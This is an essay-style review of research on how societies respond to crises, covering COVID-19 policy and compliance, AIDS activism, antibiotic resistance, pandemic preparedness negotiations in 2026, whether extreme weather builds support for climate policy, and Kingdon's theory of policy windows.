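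Governments also copied one another. Abiel Sebhatu and colleagues studied when the mostly rich members of the OECD adopted measures such as closing schools in early 2020. A government's timing depended strongly on how many nearby countries had already acted, and much less on its own cases and deaths. Stronger democracies were slower to act but more sensitive to what other countries did. A politician who closes schools after neighbouring countries have done so takes less political risk and can learn from their experience.

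### Memories of SARS

Taiwan began inspecting passengers on flights from Wuhan on 31 December 2019, the day the city announced the outbreak. The respiratory disease SARS had killed dozens of people in Taiwan in 2003, and the government had set up a central command for epidemics the following year. Taiwan recorded only seven COVID-19 deaths in 2020, in a population of more than 23 million.

South Korea learned from a 2015 outbreak of MERS, a disease related to COVID-19, which killed 38 people there. Its government changed the law so that laboratories could use unapproved tests in an emergency. In late January 2020, when the country had only a handful of COVID-19 cases, officials asked companies to develop tests and authorised the first one about a week later.

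Experience of SARS does not fully explain which countries acted early against COVID-19. SARS killed 44 people in Canada, and a public inquiry recommended reforms, but in 2019 the government threw out about two million expired masks from its emergency stockpile without replacing them. China had more SARS deaths than any other country, yet local officials in Wuhan reprimanded doctors who warned their colleagues about the new virus. New Zealand, which SARS had hardly touched, locked down on 25 March 2020, before its first COVID-19 death.

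A past epidemic seems to help mainly when it leaves behind a working agency, a law or a stockpile that somebody maintains. It may also leave habits, as in Hong Kong and Taiwan, where people put on masks in January 2020 without much prompting. But the places that had suffered from SARS are also close to China and receive many travellers from there, which gave them another reason to act early.

### Why cooperation was easier than on climate change

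Someone who stayed at home in March 2020 immediately lowered their own risk of infection. The psychologist Janet Swim told Hijazi that this aligned personal and collective interests, which does not happen with climate change.

If each infected person passes the virus to three others, as was roughly true early in the pandemic, and all four are in equal danger, a person who avoids infection gets about a quarter of the immediate benefit. Someone who cuts their emissions shares the benefit with eight billion people and with future generations.

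But the four people were usually not in equal danger. Andrew Levin and colleagues estimated in 2020 that the virus killed about 0.01% of infected 25-year-olds and 4.6% of infected 75-year-olds. A 25-year-old who would have infected three 75-year-olds would therefore have received less than a thousandth of the benefit from staying at home. For young people the epidemic was much closer to a collective action problem, and many stayed at home anyway.

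Concern for others seems to be part of why societies mobilised. In mid-March 2020, Jillian Jordan, Erez Yoeli and David Rand showed Americans messages about preventing infection. Stressing the benefits to the public made people more willing to take precautions than stressing the benefits to themselves. By late April, the two messages worked about equally well. The experiments measured only people's intentions.

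Meijers, Scholz and colleagues (2021), in *Learning from the COVID-19 pandemic to combat climate change*, asked 534 people to rate how important eight motives were for their own action on each crisis. Respondents rated most motives as more important for COVID-19, but fear and threats to themselves were slightly more important for climate change. The largest difference was in government policy, which they rated 1.2 standard deviations more important for COVID-19. People who believed their own contribution mattered to the collective effort did more about both crises.

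This was a survey of mostly European volunteers, 85% of whom had a degree, and people are often wrong about why they do things. The respondents' answers still fit the American evidence that a declaration of emergency changes behaviour even without forbidding anything. A government that closes schools also shows people that it takes the danger seriously and that their neighbours will make the same sacrifice. Few governments have done anything comparable about the climate.

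Governments also compensated many people who lost out. Britain paid 80% of furloughed workers' wages, up to £2,500 a month, and the United States passed a relief package worth more than $2 trillion in March 2020. People expected the measures to be temporary, so no industry faced permanent closure the way coal mining does under a serious climate policy.

Lockdowns were much harder to bear where governments did not pay people to stay home. The PRIME Commission, a group of experts convened by *The Lancet* and the National University of Singapore, compared the response in 20 countries. It found that restrictions on movement wiped out the incomes of millions of people in countries such as Ethiopia and Indonesia, and left some households hungry within days (Cullinan, 2026, *As Global Pandemic Approach Flounders, Experts Offer Blueprint To Protect All Citizens*). People who kept going out to work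 did not necessarily care less about the virus than those who stayed home.

### How long people kept their distance

On 12 March 2020 England's chief medical officer, Chris Whitty, said that people would tire of restrictions if the government introduced them too early. Researchers later tested this idea, and their account, *Flagging vs rising adherence*, says that governments that were slow to respond, including Britain's, had cited such worries.

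*A worldwide assessment of changes in adherence to COVID-19 protective behaviours* (Petherick, Goldszmidt and colleagues, 2021), the largest study of what people actually did, combined 238,797 survey responses from 14 countries with phone data from 124. It measured how much behaviour changed after the first month of restrictions in each country, adjusting for how strict the rules were at the time. Without that adjustment, people who went out because the rules had relaxed would look as if they were breaking them.

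| Behaviour | Five to six months after the first rules | Latest measurement, seven to nine months after |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding gatherings (five-point scale) | Down 0.68 | Down 0.54 |
| Avoiding going out (five-point scale) | Down 0.54 | Down 0.46 |
| Visits to shops and leisure venues | Up 19.3 percentage points | Up 15.6 percentage points |
| Wearing a mask (five-point scale) | Up 0.73 | Up 0.99 |

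People distanced less and less, then slightly more as new waves arrived in the autumn. Mask-wearing rose throughout. These trends may have differed because distancing means giving something up every day, whereas wearing a mask is easy and soon becomes a habit. Masks also became easier to buy, and official advice about them became clearer.

The burden of distancing can't be purely financial, because distancing declined more in rich countries than in poor ones, though people in the poorest countries had distanced less to begin with. People with chronic illnesses, who were in more danger, kept it up better than healthy people. This fits the explanation that many people were adjusting their behaviour to their own risk instead of simply getting tired.

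Distancing also declined less in countries where people tend to trust one another, which would make sense if they were conditional cooperators. But those countries had distanced less at first, and by the end they were distancing about as much as countries with less of this trust. Trust in institutions made no consistent difference.

Researchers disagree about whether to call any of this fatigue. The psychologists Michie and West (2020), in *The concept of “fatigue” in tackling covid-19*, argued that British data did not yet show the falling compliance that the word implies, and that people who didn't follow the rules often lacked the ability or opportunity to do so. But *Development and validation of the pandemic fatigue scale* reports surveys of 34,582 people in Denmark and Germany in which those who felt more worn out and unmotivated said they followed the advice less. In an experiment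 with 1,584 people, making some of them feel less motivated reduced their intention to follow the advice.

Public fatigue was a poor reason to delay lockdowns, even if it was real. According to Petherick and colleagues, self-reported distancing fell by 15% over about five months, and distancing measured by phone data lost a little under half of its initial strength. But if infections double every three days, waiting 12 days multiplies them by 16. A government that waits that long to save people's patience starts with a far larger epidemic and probably needs a longer lockdown to control it. The length matters because people in a German experiment, cited in *Understanding public support for COVID-19 pandemic mitigation measures over time*, minded a longer lockdown more than a stricter one.

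### Getting used to the deaths

At its April 2020 peak, COVID-19 killed about 2,200 Americans a day. In January 2021 it killed more than 3,000 a day, but many more people were going out, and the deaths caused less shock.

Joel Dyer and Blas Kolic looked for psychic numbing in roughly 20 million tweets about COVID-19 from 12 countries, posted between March and June 2020. As the weeks passed, people wrote more about death, but in less emotional and more analytical language. Attention to deaths also rose more slowly than the number of deaths, much like the first of Slovic's curves.

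This is some of the best evidence that numbing occurs during a real catastrophe, since most of the earlier evidence came from hypothetical questions. But Twitter users aren't typical of the public, and calmer language doesn't prove that people cared less. By June people knew more about how the virus spread and who was in danger, so some of the early fear had been fear of the unknown. They also kept wearing masks as their tweets became calmer, so behaviour doesn't necessarily fade when emotion does.

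### AIDS and the people who organised

The difference in attention to sudden and slow deaths was especially clear in the United States in the autumn of 1982, when someone put cyanide in capsules of the painkiller Tylenol and killed seven people in the Chicago area. By the journalist Randy Shilts's later count, *The New York Times* ran a story about the poisonings every day that October. AIDS had killed about 260 Americans by then, and the paper had published six stories about it in two years, none on the front page.

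Most readers could also easily identify with the seven victims of the poisoning, whereas most of the Americans known to have AIDS were gay men or people who injected drugs. Prejudice probably explains much of the difference, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of speed. Coverage of AIDS jumped in 1985, when the film star Rock Hudson announced that he had the disease. President Reagan gave his first major speech on AIDS in May 1987, after more than 20,000 Americans had died.

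The AIDS protest group ACT UP formed in New York in March 1987 to demand faster access to experimental drugs. In October 1988, more than a thousand protesters surrounded the headquarters of the Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines. Some activists taught themselves enough immunology to argue with researchers about how to design trials. The agency announced faster procedures within days of the protest and later began approving drugs on early signs that they worked. After combination treatments arrived in 1996, American AIDS deaths fell by almost half in a year.

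Scientists were already looking for drugs, and research budgets had been rising since the early 1980s, so ACT UP doesn't deserve all the credit. The effect of activism is easier to see in South Africa. Effective drugs existed, but the president, Thabo Mbeki, doubted that HIV caused AIDS. Campaigners took the government to court, and in 2002 the judges ordered it to provide a drug that helps prevent mothers from infecting their babies.

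Mancur Olson's theory of collective action helps explain why AIDS produced such a strong movement. People with HIV had an enormous personal stake in new drugs and could learn from a blood test that they were infected. In cities like New York and San Francisco, many also belonged to communities that had organised politically before the epidemic. Because the disease progressed slowly, people with the virus had years in which to act.

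### Antibiotic resistance

Antibiotic-resistant bacteria directly caused about 1.14 million deaths in 2021, according to a large study published in 2024. That is more people than AIDS kills in a year, but there has been no movement comparable to AIDS activism. Patients die of pneumonia, infected wounds or blood poisoning, and their families may never learn that the drugs failed because of resistance. Those who recover have no lasting condition that would lead them to join a patients' group.

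Many people also misunderstand antibiotic resistance. In a 2015 WHO survey of 12 countries, 76% of respondents thought it means that the body becomes resistant to antibiotics, when in fact the bacteria do. Someone who believes this and rarely takes antibiotics could easily conclude that they are safe.

Antibiotic use is a collective action problem too. A doctor who prescribes an antibiotic for a cough that is probably viral gives the patient a small chance of benefit now, but adds slightly to the bacterial resistance that everyone faces later. Drug companies have a similar problem, because doctors keep new antibiotics in reserve to preserve their effectiveness, which benefits the public but leaves the company with very few sales. The American firm Achaogen won approval for a new antibiotic in 2018 and filed for bankruptcy less than a year later.

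Changing the incentives or expectations of a few professionals has worked better than informing the public. In an English trial led by Michael Hallsworth, the chief medical officer wrote to the family doctors who prescribed the most antibiotics to say that 80% of practices in their area prescribed fewer. Their prescribing fell by about 3%, while leaflets and posters for patients made no detectable difference. England has also begun paying companies a fixed annual fee for access to certain new antibiotics, however many doses doctors use.

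### Panic and neglect

Public health experts call the rise and fall of interest in epidemics the cycle of panic and neglect. The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, a panel that WHO and the World Bank set up after the West African Ebola epidemic, warned about this cycle in September 2019, three months before the first reports of COVID-19 from Wuhan. In its May 2026 statement, *The world is on the edge of even greater pandemic damage*, the Board concluded that the world "is not safer from pandemics" and that investment was failing to keep up with the risk.

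In October 2026 the UN General Assembly adopted a declaration on pandemics, which estimates that preparedness is underfunded by $15 billion a year. Cullinan (2026) reports in *With Only Three 'No' Votes, UN Adopts Political Declaration On Pandemic Preparedness* that 153 countries voted for it and only the United States, Israel and Argentina voted against. An alliance of campaign groups welcomed the declaration but complained that it contains few measurable commitments or deadlines.

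The Pandemic Fund, which the World Bank hosts, awarded $499.6 million to 20 projects in February 2026 (Fletcher, 2026, *The Crisis That Didn't Happen*). That is about a thirtieth of the $15 billion annual gap. Closing the gap for a century would cost $1.5 trillion, whereas the International Monetary Fund estimated that COVID-19 would cost the world economy $13.8 trillion by 2024. The spending would pay for itself if it prevented a ninth of the damage from one such pandemic, even without counting the lives saved.

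National budgets are moving the other way. Germany's draft budget for 2027 cuts money for global health and crisis preparedness while defence spending rises (Sassmannshausen, 2026, *Germany Plans More Cuts To Global Health Funding*). Some health officials and drug company executives have responded by urging governments to treat preparedness as national security (Sassmannshausen, 2026, *Treat Pandemic Preparedness As Strategic ‘Biodefence’, Industry And Health Leaders Urge*). This might protect the funding, though the companies would benefit too. A government that sees vaccines as part of its defence may also be less willing to share them.

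### The unfinished agreement

The most ambitious international response to COVID-19 is the Pandemic Agreement, a binding treaty that WHO members adopted on 20 May 2025. It can't take effect until members agree on an annex about sharing dangerous pathogens and the products that companies develop from them. Negotiators missed their original target of May 2026 for the annex.

The annex deals with a collective action problem. Everyone benefits when a country quickly shares samples of a new virus, but the country itself may suffer for it. When scientists in South Africa reported the Omicron variant in November 2021, other governments banned flights from southern Africa within days. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing samples of bird flu because it expected foreign companies to turn them into vaccines that Indonesians could not afford.

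African countries therefore insist that access to pathogens must come with a share of the benefits, as Cullinan (2026) reports in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*. Under their proposal, samples and genetic data would stay in the country or region of origin, and manufacturers would have to sign a benefit-sharing contract before using them. Some negotiators object that companies may be able to get the genetic sequences anyway. Pakistan replied that countries will share faster when they can see what they get in return.

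After two weeks of talks in November 2026, the Brazilian co-chair reported considerable progress on both access and benefits, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026). WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) reports that members now aim to finish by the World Health Assembly in May 2027. Even then, 60 countries must ratify the treaty before it takes effect. Fading interest is not the only reason for the slow pace. Poorer countries remember waiting for vaccines in 2021 and have good reason not to sign a weak deal.

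### Backlash

The United States withdrew from WHO partly because of the COVID-19 pandemic, not out of neglect. *After 78 years as a founding member, U.S. fully withdraws from WHO* (Stobbe and Shastri, 2026) reports that the government completed its withdrawal on 22 January 2026, leaving more than $130 million unpaid. The official statement, CDC's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026), gives as reasons WHO's "mishandling of the COVID-19 pandemic", its failure to reform and its lack of independence from member states.

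The US health department also cut research on mRNA vaccines, which instruct the body to make a piece of a virus. In May 2025 it cancelled a nearly $600 million contract with the drug company Moderna for a bird flu vaccine, according to The Cancer Letter's *HHS halts nearly $500M in mRNA-related vaccine contracts*. In August it began winding down 22 more projects worth nearly $500 million. The department said the vaccines were ineffective against respiratory infections such as COVID-19 and influenza, according to Bloomberg Law's *HHS Cancels mRNA Vaccine Projects Worth About $500 Million* (2025).

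The vaccines became much worse at preventing infection as the coronavirus changed, but they still protected people well against severe illness. Oliver Watson and colleagues estimated that COVID-19 vaccines prevented at least 14 million deaths in their first year. People who avoided severe illness can't know whether the vaccine was the reason, while those who caught the virus after vaccination know that it didn't stop the infection.

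The main advantage of mRNA in an emergency is speed. Moderna injected the first volunteer in its COVID-19 vaccine trial on 16 March 2020, about nine weeks after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. Companies still make most flu vaccines by growing the virus in hens' eggs, which takes about six months.

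## Does extreme weather build support for climate action?

COVID-19 frightened people for a while, and then governments had years to forget it. Climate change should be harder to forget because it brings new disasters every year. People soon treat warmer weather as normal, so many campaigners hope that storms, fires and floods will build support for climate action, since they can turn a slow-building catastrophe into a series of sudden ones.

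A disaster can build support for climate policy only if people live through it or follow it closely, link it to climate change, worry more as a result, and then back policies that cut emissions rather than just a higher river wall. AlphaGalileo's *Extreme weather shapes climate change perceptions worldwide* describes a global study in which about two in ten Europeans said they had lived through an extreme event in the past five years. Suppose half of them blamed climate change, and a fifth of that half began supporting climate policy. National support would rise by 2 percentage points, which an ordinary poll could hardly detect.

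### How much does bad weather change opinion?

Howe, Marlon and colleagues (2019) reviewed 73 papers in *How will climate change shape climate opinion?*, which Hyde and Albarracín cite, and found a weak effect at best.

The results depend heavily on how researchers measure experience. Of the 32 papers that asked people whether they had experienced unusual weather or its effects, 27 found that those who said yes were more concerned about climate change or more likely to believe in it. But people who already worry about the climate are more likely to remember a summer as strange, so concern may cause the reported experience.

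Weather records avoid that problem, and studies that use them find weaker effects. Some found that people were more concerned after a few unusually warm days or weeks, but the effect was small and faded as the weather cooled. The largest American study, with 348,500 survey responses from 1999 to 2017, linked higher average temperatures in a state to a small but consistent rise in worry. Studies that tracked how opinions changed over several years mostly found little or no effect of local temperature.

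Disasters did little more to build support for climate action. A flood in Boulder, Colorado, and a drought in the American Midwest left climate opinions unchanged, and British studies of floods have had conflicting results. In New Jersey, however, people who had suffered more from hurricanes were more likely to support politicians who favoured climate action.

*A meta-analysis of the relationship between climate change experience and climate change perception* (Xia, Ye and colleagues, 2022) combined 302 results from 70 articles. The average correlation between experience and opinion was 0.098, so experience accounts for about 1% of the differences in opinion. Simpler ways of averaging gave a correlation of about 0.054, or 0.3% of the differences. These figures may be too high, because the results were lopsided in a way that suggests journals preferred positive findings.

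Following the same people over time is a better test, because it compares each person's views with their own earlier ones. Visconti and Young (2024), in *The effect of different extreme weather events on attitudes toward climate change*, used a survey that questioned roughly 9,400 Americans in 2010, 2012 and 2014. They compared how views changed among people whose counties had a federally declared disaster and among people whose counties had none.

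Floods, hurricanes and severe storms had no detectable effect. Fires moved people 0.08 points on a five-point scale towards accepting climate change and wanting action, but the effect had disappeared by the next measurement. Even the result for fires may be due to chance, because testing four types of disaster would give about a 19% chance of at least one significant result if none had any effect. However, the method probably misses some real effects, since many people in a county with a declared flood did not experience the flood themselves.

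### Wildfires and ballot measures

Votes are better evidence of support for climate action than survey answers, particularly when voters will have to pay for the result. In *Wildfire Exposure Increases Pro-Environment Voting within Democratic but Not Republican Areas* (2020), Hazlett and Mildenberger studied four California ballot measures from three elections. One was Proposition 87 in 2006, which would have taxed the state's oil producers to raise $4 billion for clean energy.

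Fires start in dry hills and rarely in city centres, so burned areas differ from unburned ones. The researchers therefore used the timing of fires, since a fire shortly before an election can affect the vote but one afterwards can't.

Support for the California ballot measures rose by 5 to 6 percentage points among people living within 5 kilometres of a recent wildfire. The effect shrank with distance and was close to zero beyond 15 kilometres. Proposition 87 lost with about 45% of the vote, so the same increase statewide would have brought it close to passing. But only a small minority of Californians live that close to a recent fire.

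The rise was concentrated in areas that vote Democratic, with almost none in Republican ones. This is a little surprising, because Republican areas have more opponents left to persuade. Hazlett and Mildenberger conclude that a disaster makes people act mostly where they already believe in climate change. Visconti and Young cite a consistent finding from a comparison of communities after disasters, that residents of Democratic places were more likely to connect the weather with climate change.

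Because ballots are secret, the researchers could compare only areas, so some of the voters who changed their minds in Democratic neighbourhoods may have been Republicans. In contrast to the ballot results, a Stanford survey suggests that personal experience of wildfires may narrow the gap between the parties on climate policy (Stanford News, 2020). The survey was partly about adaptation, or preparing for the effects of climate change. A Republican whose town has burned might well want firebreaks and stricter building rules but not a tax on oil.

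Swiss voters, who decide many policies by referendum, seem to react similarly. Baccini and Leemann (2020), in *Do natural disasters help the environment?*, found that local disasters such as floods and landslides increased votes for climate measures. Ten months after a disaster, affected and unaffected places voted alike. So a disaster would have to hit many people shortly before a vote to influence a national decision.

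### Germany's floods of 2021

In Germany, extreme weather came close to building support for climate action. In July 2021, about two months before a federal election, floods killed more than 180 people in the west of the country. The Greens were the obvious choice for voters who blamed climate change, because the party had campaigned on it for decades.

In *Disaster Relief Over Climate Action*, published in The Journal of Politics, Hanno Hilbig and Sascha Riaz compared local election results and survey answers from more than 600,000 Germans before and after the floods. They found that being flooded had a negligible effect on people's climate concern and on whether they voted Green. Even in the worst-hit region, the swing to the Greens was only about two points larger than in unaffected counties in the same state.

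Support for the Greens rose across the country immediately after the floods, but the increase disappeared within weeks. Hilbig and Riaz attribute the rise to heavy news coverage. In the flooded areas, the politicians who gained support were incumbents promising money for reconstruction, much as the German government gained after the Elbe flood of 2002. People who have just lost their homes need money and help to rebuild, which a carbon price does not provide.

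Garside and Zhai, in *If not now, when?* (2022), found a slightly larger effect on the same election. Voters in the affected areas were 0.4 to 1.6 points more likely to vote Green. For comparison, the party gained almost 6 points nationally between 2017 and 2021. The local gains tended to be larger where the damage was less severe, and Garside and Zhai found no evidence that people in flooded areas had come to see climate change as a higher priority.

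Arin, Devereux and colleagues followed individual voters in *Flooding the vote* (2025) and found much bigger shifts in both directions. Exposure to the floods made people who had not previously voted Green four to five points more likely to do so, but made previous Green voters less likely to stay with the party.

The Greens' losses among their 2017 voters were probably too small to cancel out their gains among other voters, so cancellation is unlikely to explain why earlier studies found so little. Only about 9% of voters chose the Greens in 2017. If everyone else became 4.5 points more likely to vote Green, the party would gain about 4 points in the flooded areas. For the overall gain to be as small as Garside and Zhai's estimate, support among its former voters would have to fall by about 30 to 40 points, which seems far too much.

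A more likely reason is that people moved. Arin and colleagues found that those who left the flood zones reacted more strongly than those who stayed. A study that compares places counts the people who left as residents of unaffected areas, so it underestimates the floods' effect.

The floods may also have simply unsettled people's voting habits. Previous Green voters could only move away from the party and everyone else could only move towards it, so unsettled habits alone would produce the pattern that Arin and colleagues observed.

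Politicians reacted even less than voters did. LSE (2025) describes an analysis of 260,000 press releases from 68 parties in nine European countries between 2010 and 2020. After natural disasters, only Green parties paid more attention to the environment, and the increase lasted about a week.

The most encouraging European evidence concerns slow-building weather. Hoffmann, Muttarak and colleagues (2022) found that unusual temperatures, heat episodes and dry spells noticeably raised both environmental concern and voting for Green parties. The effect was stronger in cool or temperate regions than around the Mediterranean, where people are used to heat. A hot, dry summer may affect voters more than a flood because it is easier to connect with global warming, and because it reaches millions of people without leaving them to rebuild their homes.

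### Blaming the climate

Whether a flood affects someone's view of climate policy presumably depends on whether they think climate change contributed to it. Scientists use event attribution to estimate how much climate change altered the odds of a particular event. They compare how often such weather occurs in today's climate and in a simulated climate without human emissions.

World Weather Attribution, a group that estimates climate change's role in disasters soon after they happen, calculated that climate change had made rain like that behind the German floods 1.2 to 9 times as likely. By that estimate, between one in nine and five in six such downpours would have happened anyway, so it does not give voters a yes-or-no answer on whether climate change caused the floods.

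Cologna, Meiler and colleagues (2025), in *Extreme weather event attribution predicts climate policy support across the world*, analysed a survey of 71,922 people in 68 countries. Respondents rated how much climate change had increased the impact of six kinds of extreme weather in their own country, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (very much). The average rating was 3.8, and every country's average was above the midpoint. South Americans blamed climate change most, and Northern Europeans and Africans blamed it least. One reason for the lower ratings in Africa may be that fewer people there have heard of climate change.

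The researchers also modelled what share of each country's population was exposed to seven hazards, such as river floods and heatwaves, in an average year. People who blamed climate change for extreme weather were more likely to support climate policies. For five of the seven hazards, people in more exposed countries were no more or less likely to support these policies. Support was higher in countries more exposed to wildfires and lower in those more exposed to heavy rain, but both links disappeared once the researchers controlled for each country's size and its population's general belief in climate change.

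This is weaker evidence for the importance of blame than it seems. People who favour climate policy have a reason to blame storms on climate change, so their support could be causing the blame. A real effect of exposure would also have been much harder to find than an effect of blame. The survey was anonymous, so the researchers could not tell who had been in a flood and treated everyone in a country as equally exposed. Exposure therefore varied only among some 70 countries, while blame varied among tens of thousands of individuals.

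Cologna and colleagues cite a British study which found that floods made people see climate change as a threat only if they thought climate change had caused the floods.

In the 68-country survey, people who didn't blame climate change for extreme weather were more supportive of climate policy in countries with more droughts, floods and wildfires. Those who did blame it were already supportive, so exposure was less strongly related to their support. The pattern was reversed for heatwaves and tropical cyclones, so neither result is a safe basis for a theory.

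The survey also asked about five specific policies.

| Policy | Support very much | Support moderately | Do not support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting forests and land | 82% | 15% | 3% |
| More wind, solar and other sustainable energy | 75% | 20% | 5% |
| More public transport | 64% | 30% | 6% |
| Higher carbon taxes on fossil fuels | 29% | 41% | 30% |
| Higher taxes on carbon-intensive foods | 22% | 38% | 40% |

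People like policies whose costs they don't notice. More extreme weather might strengthen support for solar panels, which are already popular, and still leave only a minority strongly in favour of carbon taxes.

### An election and six cities

A politician who dismisses climate change may prompt more discussion of it than a local disaster does. In *Climate Denial Fuels Climate Change Discussions More Than Local Climate-Related Disasters*, Shah, Seraj and Pennebaker (2021) collected 4.4 million comments from the Reddit forums of Houston, Miami, Los Angeles, San Diego, Boston and Dallas. They counted how many mentioned climate change around the time of disasters such as Hurricane Harvey, the 2016 election of Donald Trump, who had dismissed climate change for years, and climate policy news such as the American withdrawal from the Paris Agreement.

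The researchers expected disasters to start the most discussion. In the month of the event, 0.25% of comments mentioned climate change after disasters and 0.31% did after the election, but a gap that small could be chance. The difference in duration was clearer, as discussion returned to near its usual level about two months after a disaster but stayed higher for up to four months after the election.

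Shah and colleagues explain this much as Gilbert explains fear. An election puts a human face on the problem and gives people something to do about it, while people whose houses have flooded are busy repairing them. The researchers may be right, but their statistical evidence isn't very strong. The difference two months after the events would arise by chance about 4% of the time, and they made several such comparisons.

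Some of the disasters counted as local were far away. The researchers matched Los Angeles with the Camp Fire, which burned more than 400 miles to the north, and San Diego with the Carr Fire, near Redding at the other end of California. If people talk most about disasters they can see, this matching would have hidden the pattern. Trump's victory, by contrast, was national news every day for months.

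Talking on Reddit is also very different from organising. *The horror of today and the terror of tomorrow* (Uysal, Martinez and Vestergren, 2024) reports two surveys and two experiments in Germany with 1,027 people, most of them young and left-leaning. People who thought of themselves as climate activists were more willing to join both peaceful and confrontational protests. Those who expected worse damage from climate change were more willing to take peaceful action. But the experiments found no evidence that perceiving more risk caused people to act. If that holds more widely, a frightening storm will not produce many activists unless a movement recruits them.

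### The finite pool of worry

Disasters also compete with people's other worries. According to the "finite pool of worry" hypothesis, people can only worry so much, so when they worry more about one danger they worry less about others. Elke Weber applied this idea to climate change in a 2006 paper on why global warming doesn't scare people, citing a study of Argentine farmers who worried less about politics once they worried more about the climate.

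The pandemic was an unusually good test of whether a new worry reduces concern about climate change, because a huge one arrived everywhere within weeks. Darrick Evensen, Lorraine Whitmarsh and colleagues surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020 and found little sign that their concern about climate change had fallen. In June 2020, a few months after the country locked down, respondents rated climate change a bigger threat than COVID-19.

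Oleg Smirnov and Pei-Hsun Hsieh studied tweets about climate change from 2019 to 2021. On days with more COVID-19 cases and deaths, people posted fewer tweets about the climate, and those tweets expressed less fear and anger. The number of climate tweets fell even though more people were using Twitter and wildfires in the United States were burning a larger area.

These results are compatible if attention is limited but worry isn't. Someone who loses their job may talk about nothing else for months and still think climate change is as dangerous as before. Matthew Sisco, Weber and colleagues later tested both versions of the hypothesis with pandemic data. They found that COVID-19 drew attention away from climate change, but that people who worried more about the virus didn't worry less about the climate, which is evidence against the original idea.

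Political action on a danger may suffer as much when voters stop paying attention to it as when they stop being concerned about it. A government can ignore a danger that voters take seriously if those voters are thinking about something else when they vote.

Money worries probably compete with concern about the climate too. Matthew Kahn and Matthew Kotchen found that when unemployment rose in an American state, people there searched Google less for "global warming" and more for "unemployment". Hoffmann and colleagues found that the effect of extreme weather on concern and Green voting depended on how well off a region was. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, summarising that study, says that experience of climate change raises public support for action only under favourable economic conditions. The regional comparison is weaker evidence of competing worries than the Google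 searches, because richer regions differ from poorer ones in many other ways, such as education and the strength of their Green parties.

In June 2021, during the pandemic, Swiss voters narrowly rejected a law that would have raised the cost of petrol and flights to cut emissions. Swissinfo quotes newspapers saying that people look first to their wallets in hard times and, in the *Nouvelliste*, that "The Swiss are green, but not too green". Two years later, 59% of voters approved a law committing the country to net zero emissions by 2050. The second law offered subsidies and no new taxes, but the pandemic had also ended, so comparing the two votes can't separate the effect of hard times from that of the price.

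### Concern and policy in 2026

Most people still say they are concerned about climate change. In a 2024 survey of 77 countries for the UN Development Programme, 80% of people wanted their governments to do more about it. In 2025, 85% of EU citizens called it a serious problem. That year, 48% of Americans told Gallup that global warming would pose a serious threat to them in their lifetime, the highest share Gallup had recorded.

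Climate change does much worse when people have to rank it against other issues. In January 2023, Pew asked Americans which of 21 issues should be a top priority for the president and Congress, and climate change came 17th. In Germany's February 2025 election, after a campaign about migration and the economy, the Greens won 11.6% of the vote, down from almost 15% in 2021, the year of the floods.

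Public pressure for climate action seems to have faded in Switzerland too. A political scientist told Swissinfo that strong public pressure had put the climate on the political agenda but no longer exists. According to Lukas Golder of the polling firm gfs.bern, many people have the impression that the country has already done enough. His colleague Cloé Jans said that people do see more intense floods and heatwaves but know that the most serious consequences are about 20 years away. Campaigners had hoped that seeing such disasters would make people treat climate change as a present problem.

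Public concern about climate change does not reliably lead to climate policy. The United States left the Paris Agreement for the second time in January 2026, less than a year after Gallup measured record concern, and a 2025 law ended tax credits for electric cars and cut back those for wind and solar power. Part of the explanation, which national averages hide, is that American concern is heavily concentrated among Democrats, while Republicans controlled both the presidency and Congress. Canada ended its carbon charge on consumers in April 2025 under a prime minister who had spent years urging banks to take climate change seriously.

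The European Union has strengthened some climate policies and weakened or delayed others. It began charging for the carbon emitted in producing imports such as steel and cement in January 2026, and its governments and parliament agreed to cut emissions by 90% from 1990 levels by 2040. But they also let foreign carbon credits count for up to five percentage points of that target. They postponed a carbon price on heating and road fuel, the measure households would have noticed on their bills, from 2027 to 2028.

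Some of the fastest progress on climate has had little to do with worry about extreme weather. Renewables made up more than 90% of the electricity generating capacity added worldwide in 2024, and China accounted for well over half of the renewable total. Solar panels had become about 90% cheaper over the 2010s, so utilities could choose them for their price, without being concerned about extreme weather.

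## When does a shock lead to lasting reform, and when is none needed?

The German floods of 2021 barely changed how people voted, and solar power has grown mostly because panels became cheap. But some disasters do lead to new laws. The political scientist John Kingdon's 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* gives the best-known account of when this happens. It drew on nearly 250 interviews with people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington.

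Kingdon described three "streams" that run mostly independently. In the first, officials come to see some condition as a problem. In the second, experts work out proposals, often years before anybody in power wants them. The third is politics, where elections, lobbying and the public mood change what politicians are willing to do. A policy window is a short period in which a recognised problem, a ready solution and political will coincide. Large events such as elections and small ones such as the appointment of a new judge can both open a window, according to Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026).

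A solution usually has to exist before a problem gets attention, because attention often moves elsewhere before anyone can develop a solution, as Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) explain. They add that most windows of opportunity for policy change close unused.

A focusing event is a sudden, harmful, widely known event that draws public and official attention to a problem. In *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, Birkland (1998) found that most of these events change which issues dominate discussion, but that their effects depend on who is already working on the problem. In *After Disaster*, Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. Seismologists and engineers had organised around earthquakes and used each one to press for research and safer buildings. Hurricanes had no comparable group of experts, so Congress mostly discussed relief.

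Birkland describes how the 1989 Exxon Valdez oil spill in Alaska ended 14 years of deadlock in Congress over an oil spill law. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant led to less reform, partly because its damage was hard to see and partly because Americans were already divided over nuclear power. Such events therefore seem to matter most when an organised group has a proposal ready and the opposition is not too strong.

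Policy windows are easy to find in hindsight, because a law's passage can always be explained by an open window and its failure by a missing stream. Cairney (2017), in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs*, warns that the theory's flexibility is also its weakness, and that most scholars apply it superficially. A fairer test must include shocks that led to no reform and reforms that came without a shock.

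| Case | Was there a shock? | Did reform follow? |
|---|---|---|
| London smog, 1952 | Yes, with thousands of deaths | Yes, an Act in 1956 |
| Sandy Hook school shooting, 2012 | Yes | Not in Congress, until a limited law in 2022 |
| Leaded petrol | Yes in 1924, but none before the reforms of the 1970s | Not after the shock, but 50 years later |
| Tobacco | No single one | Yes, over decades |
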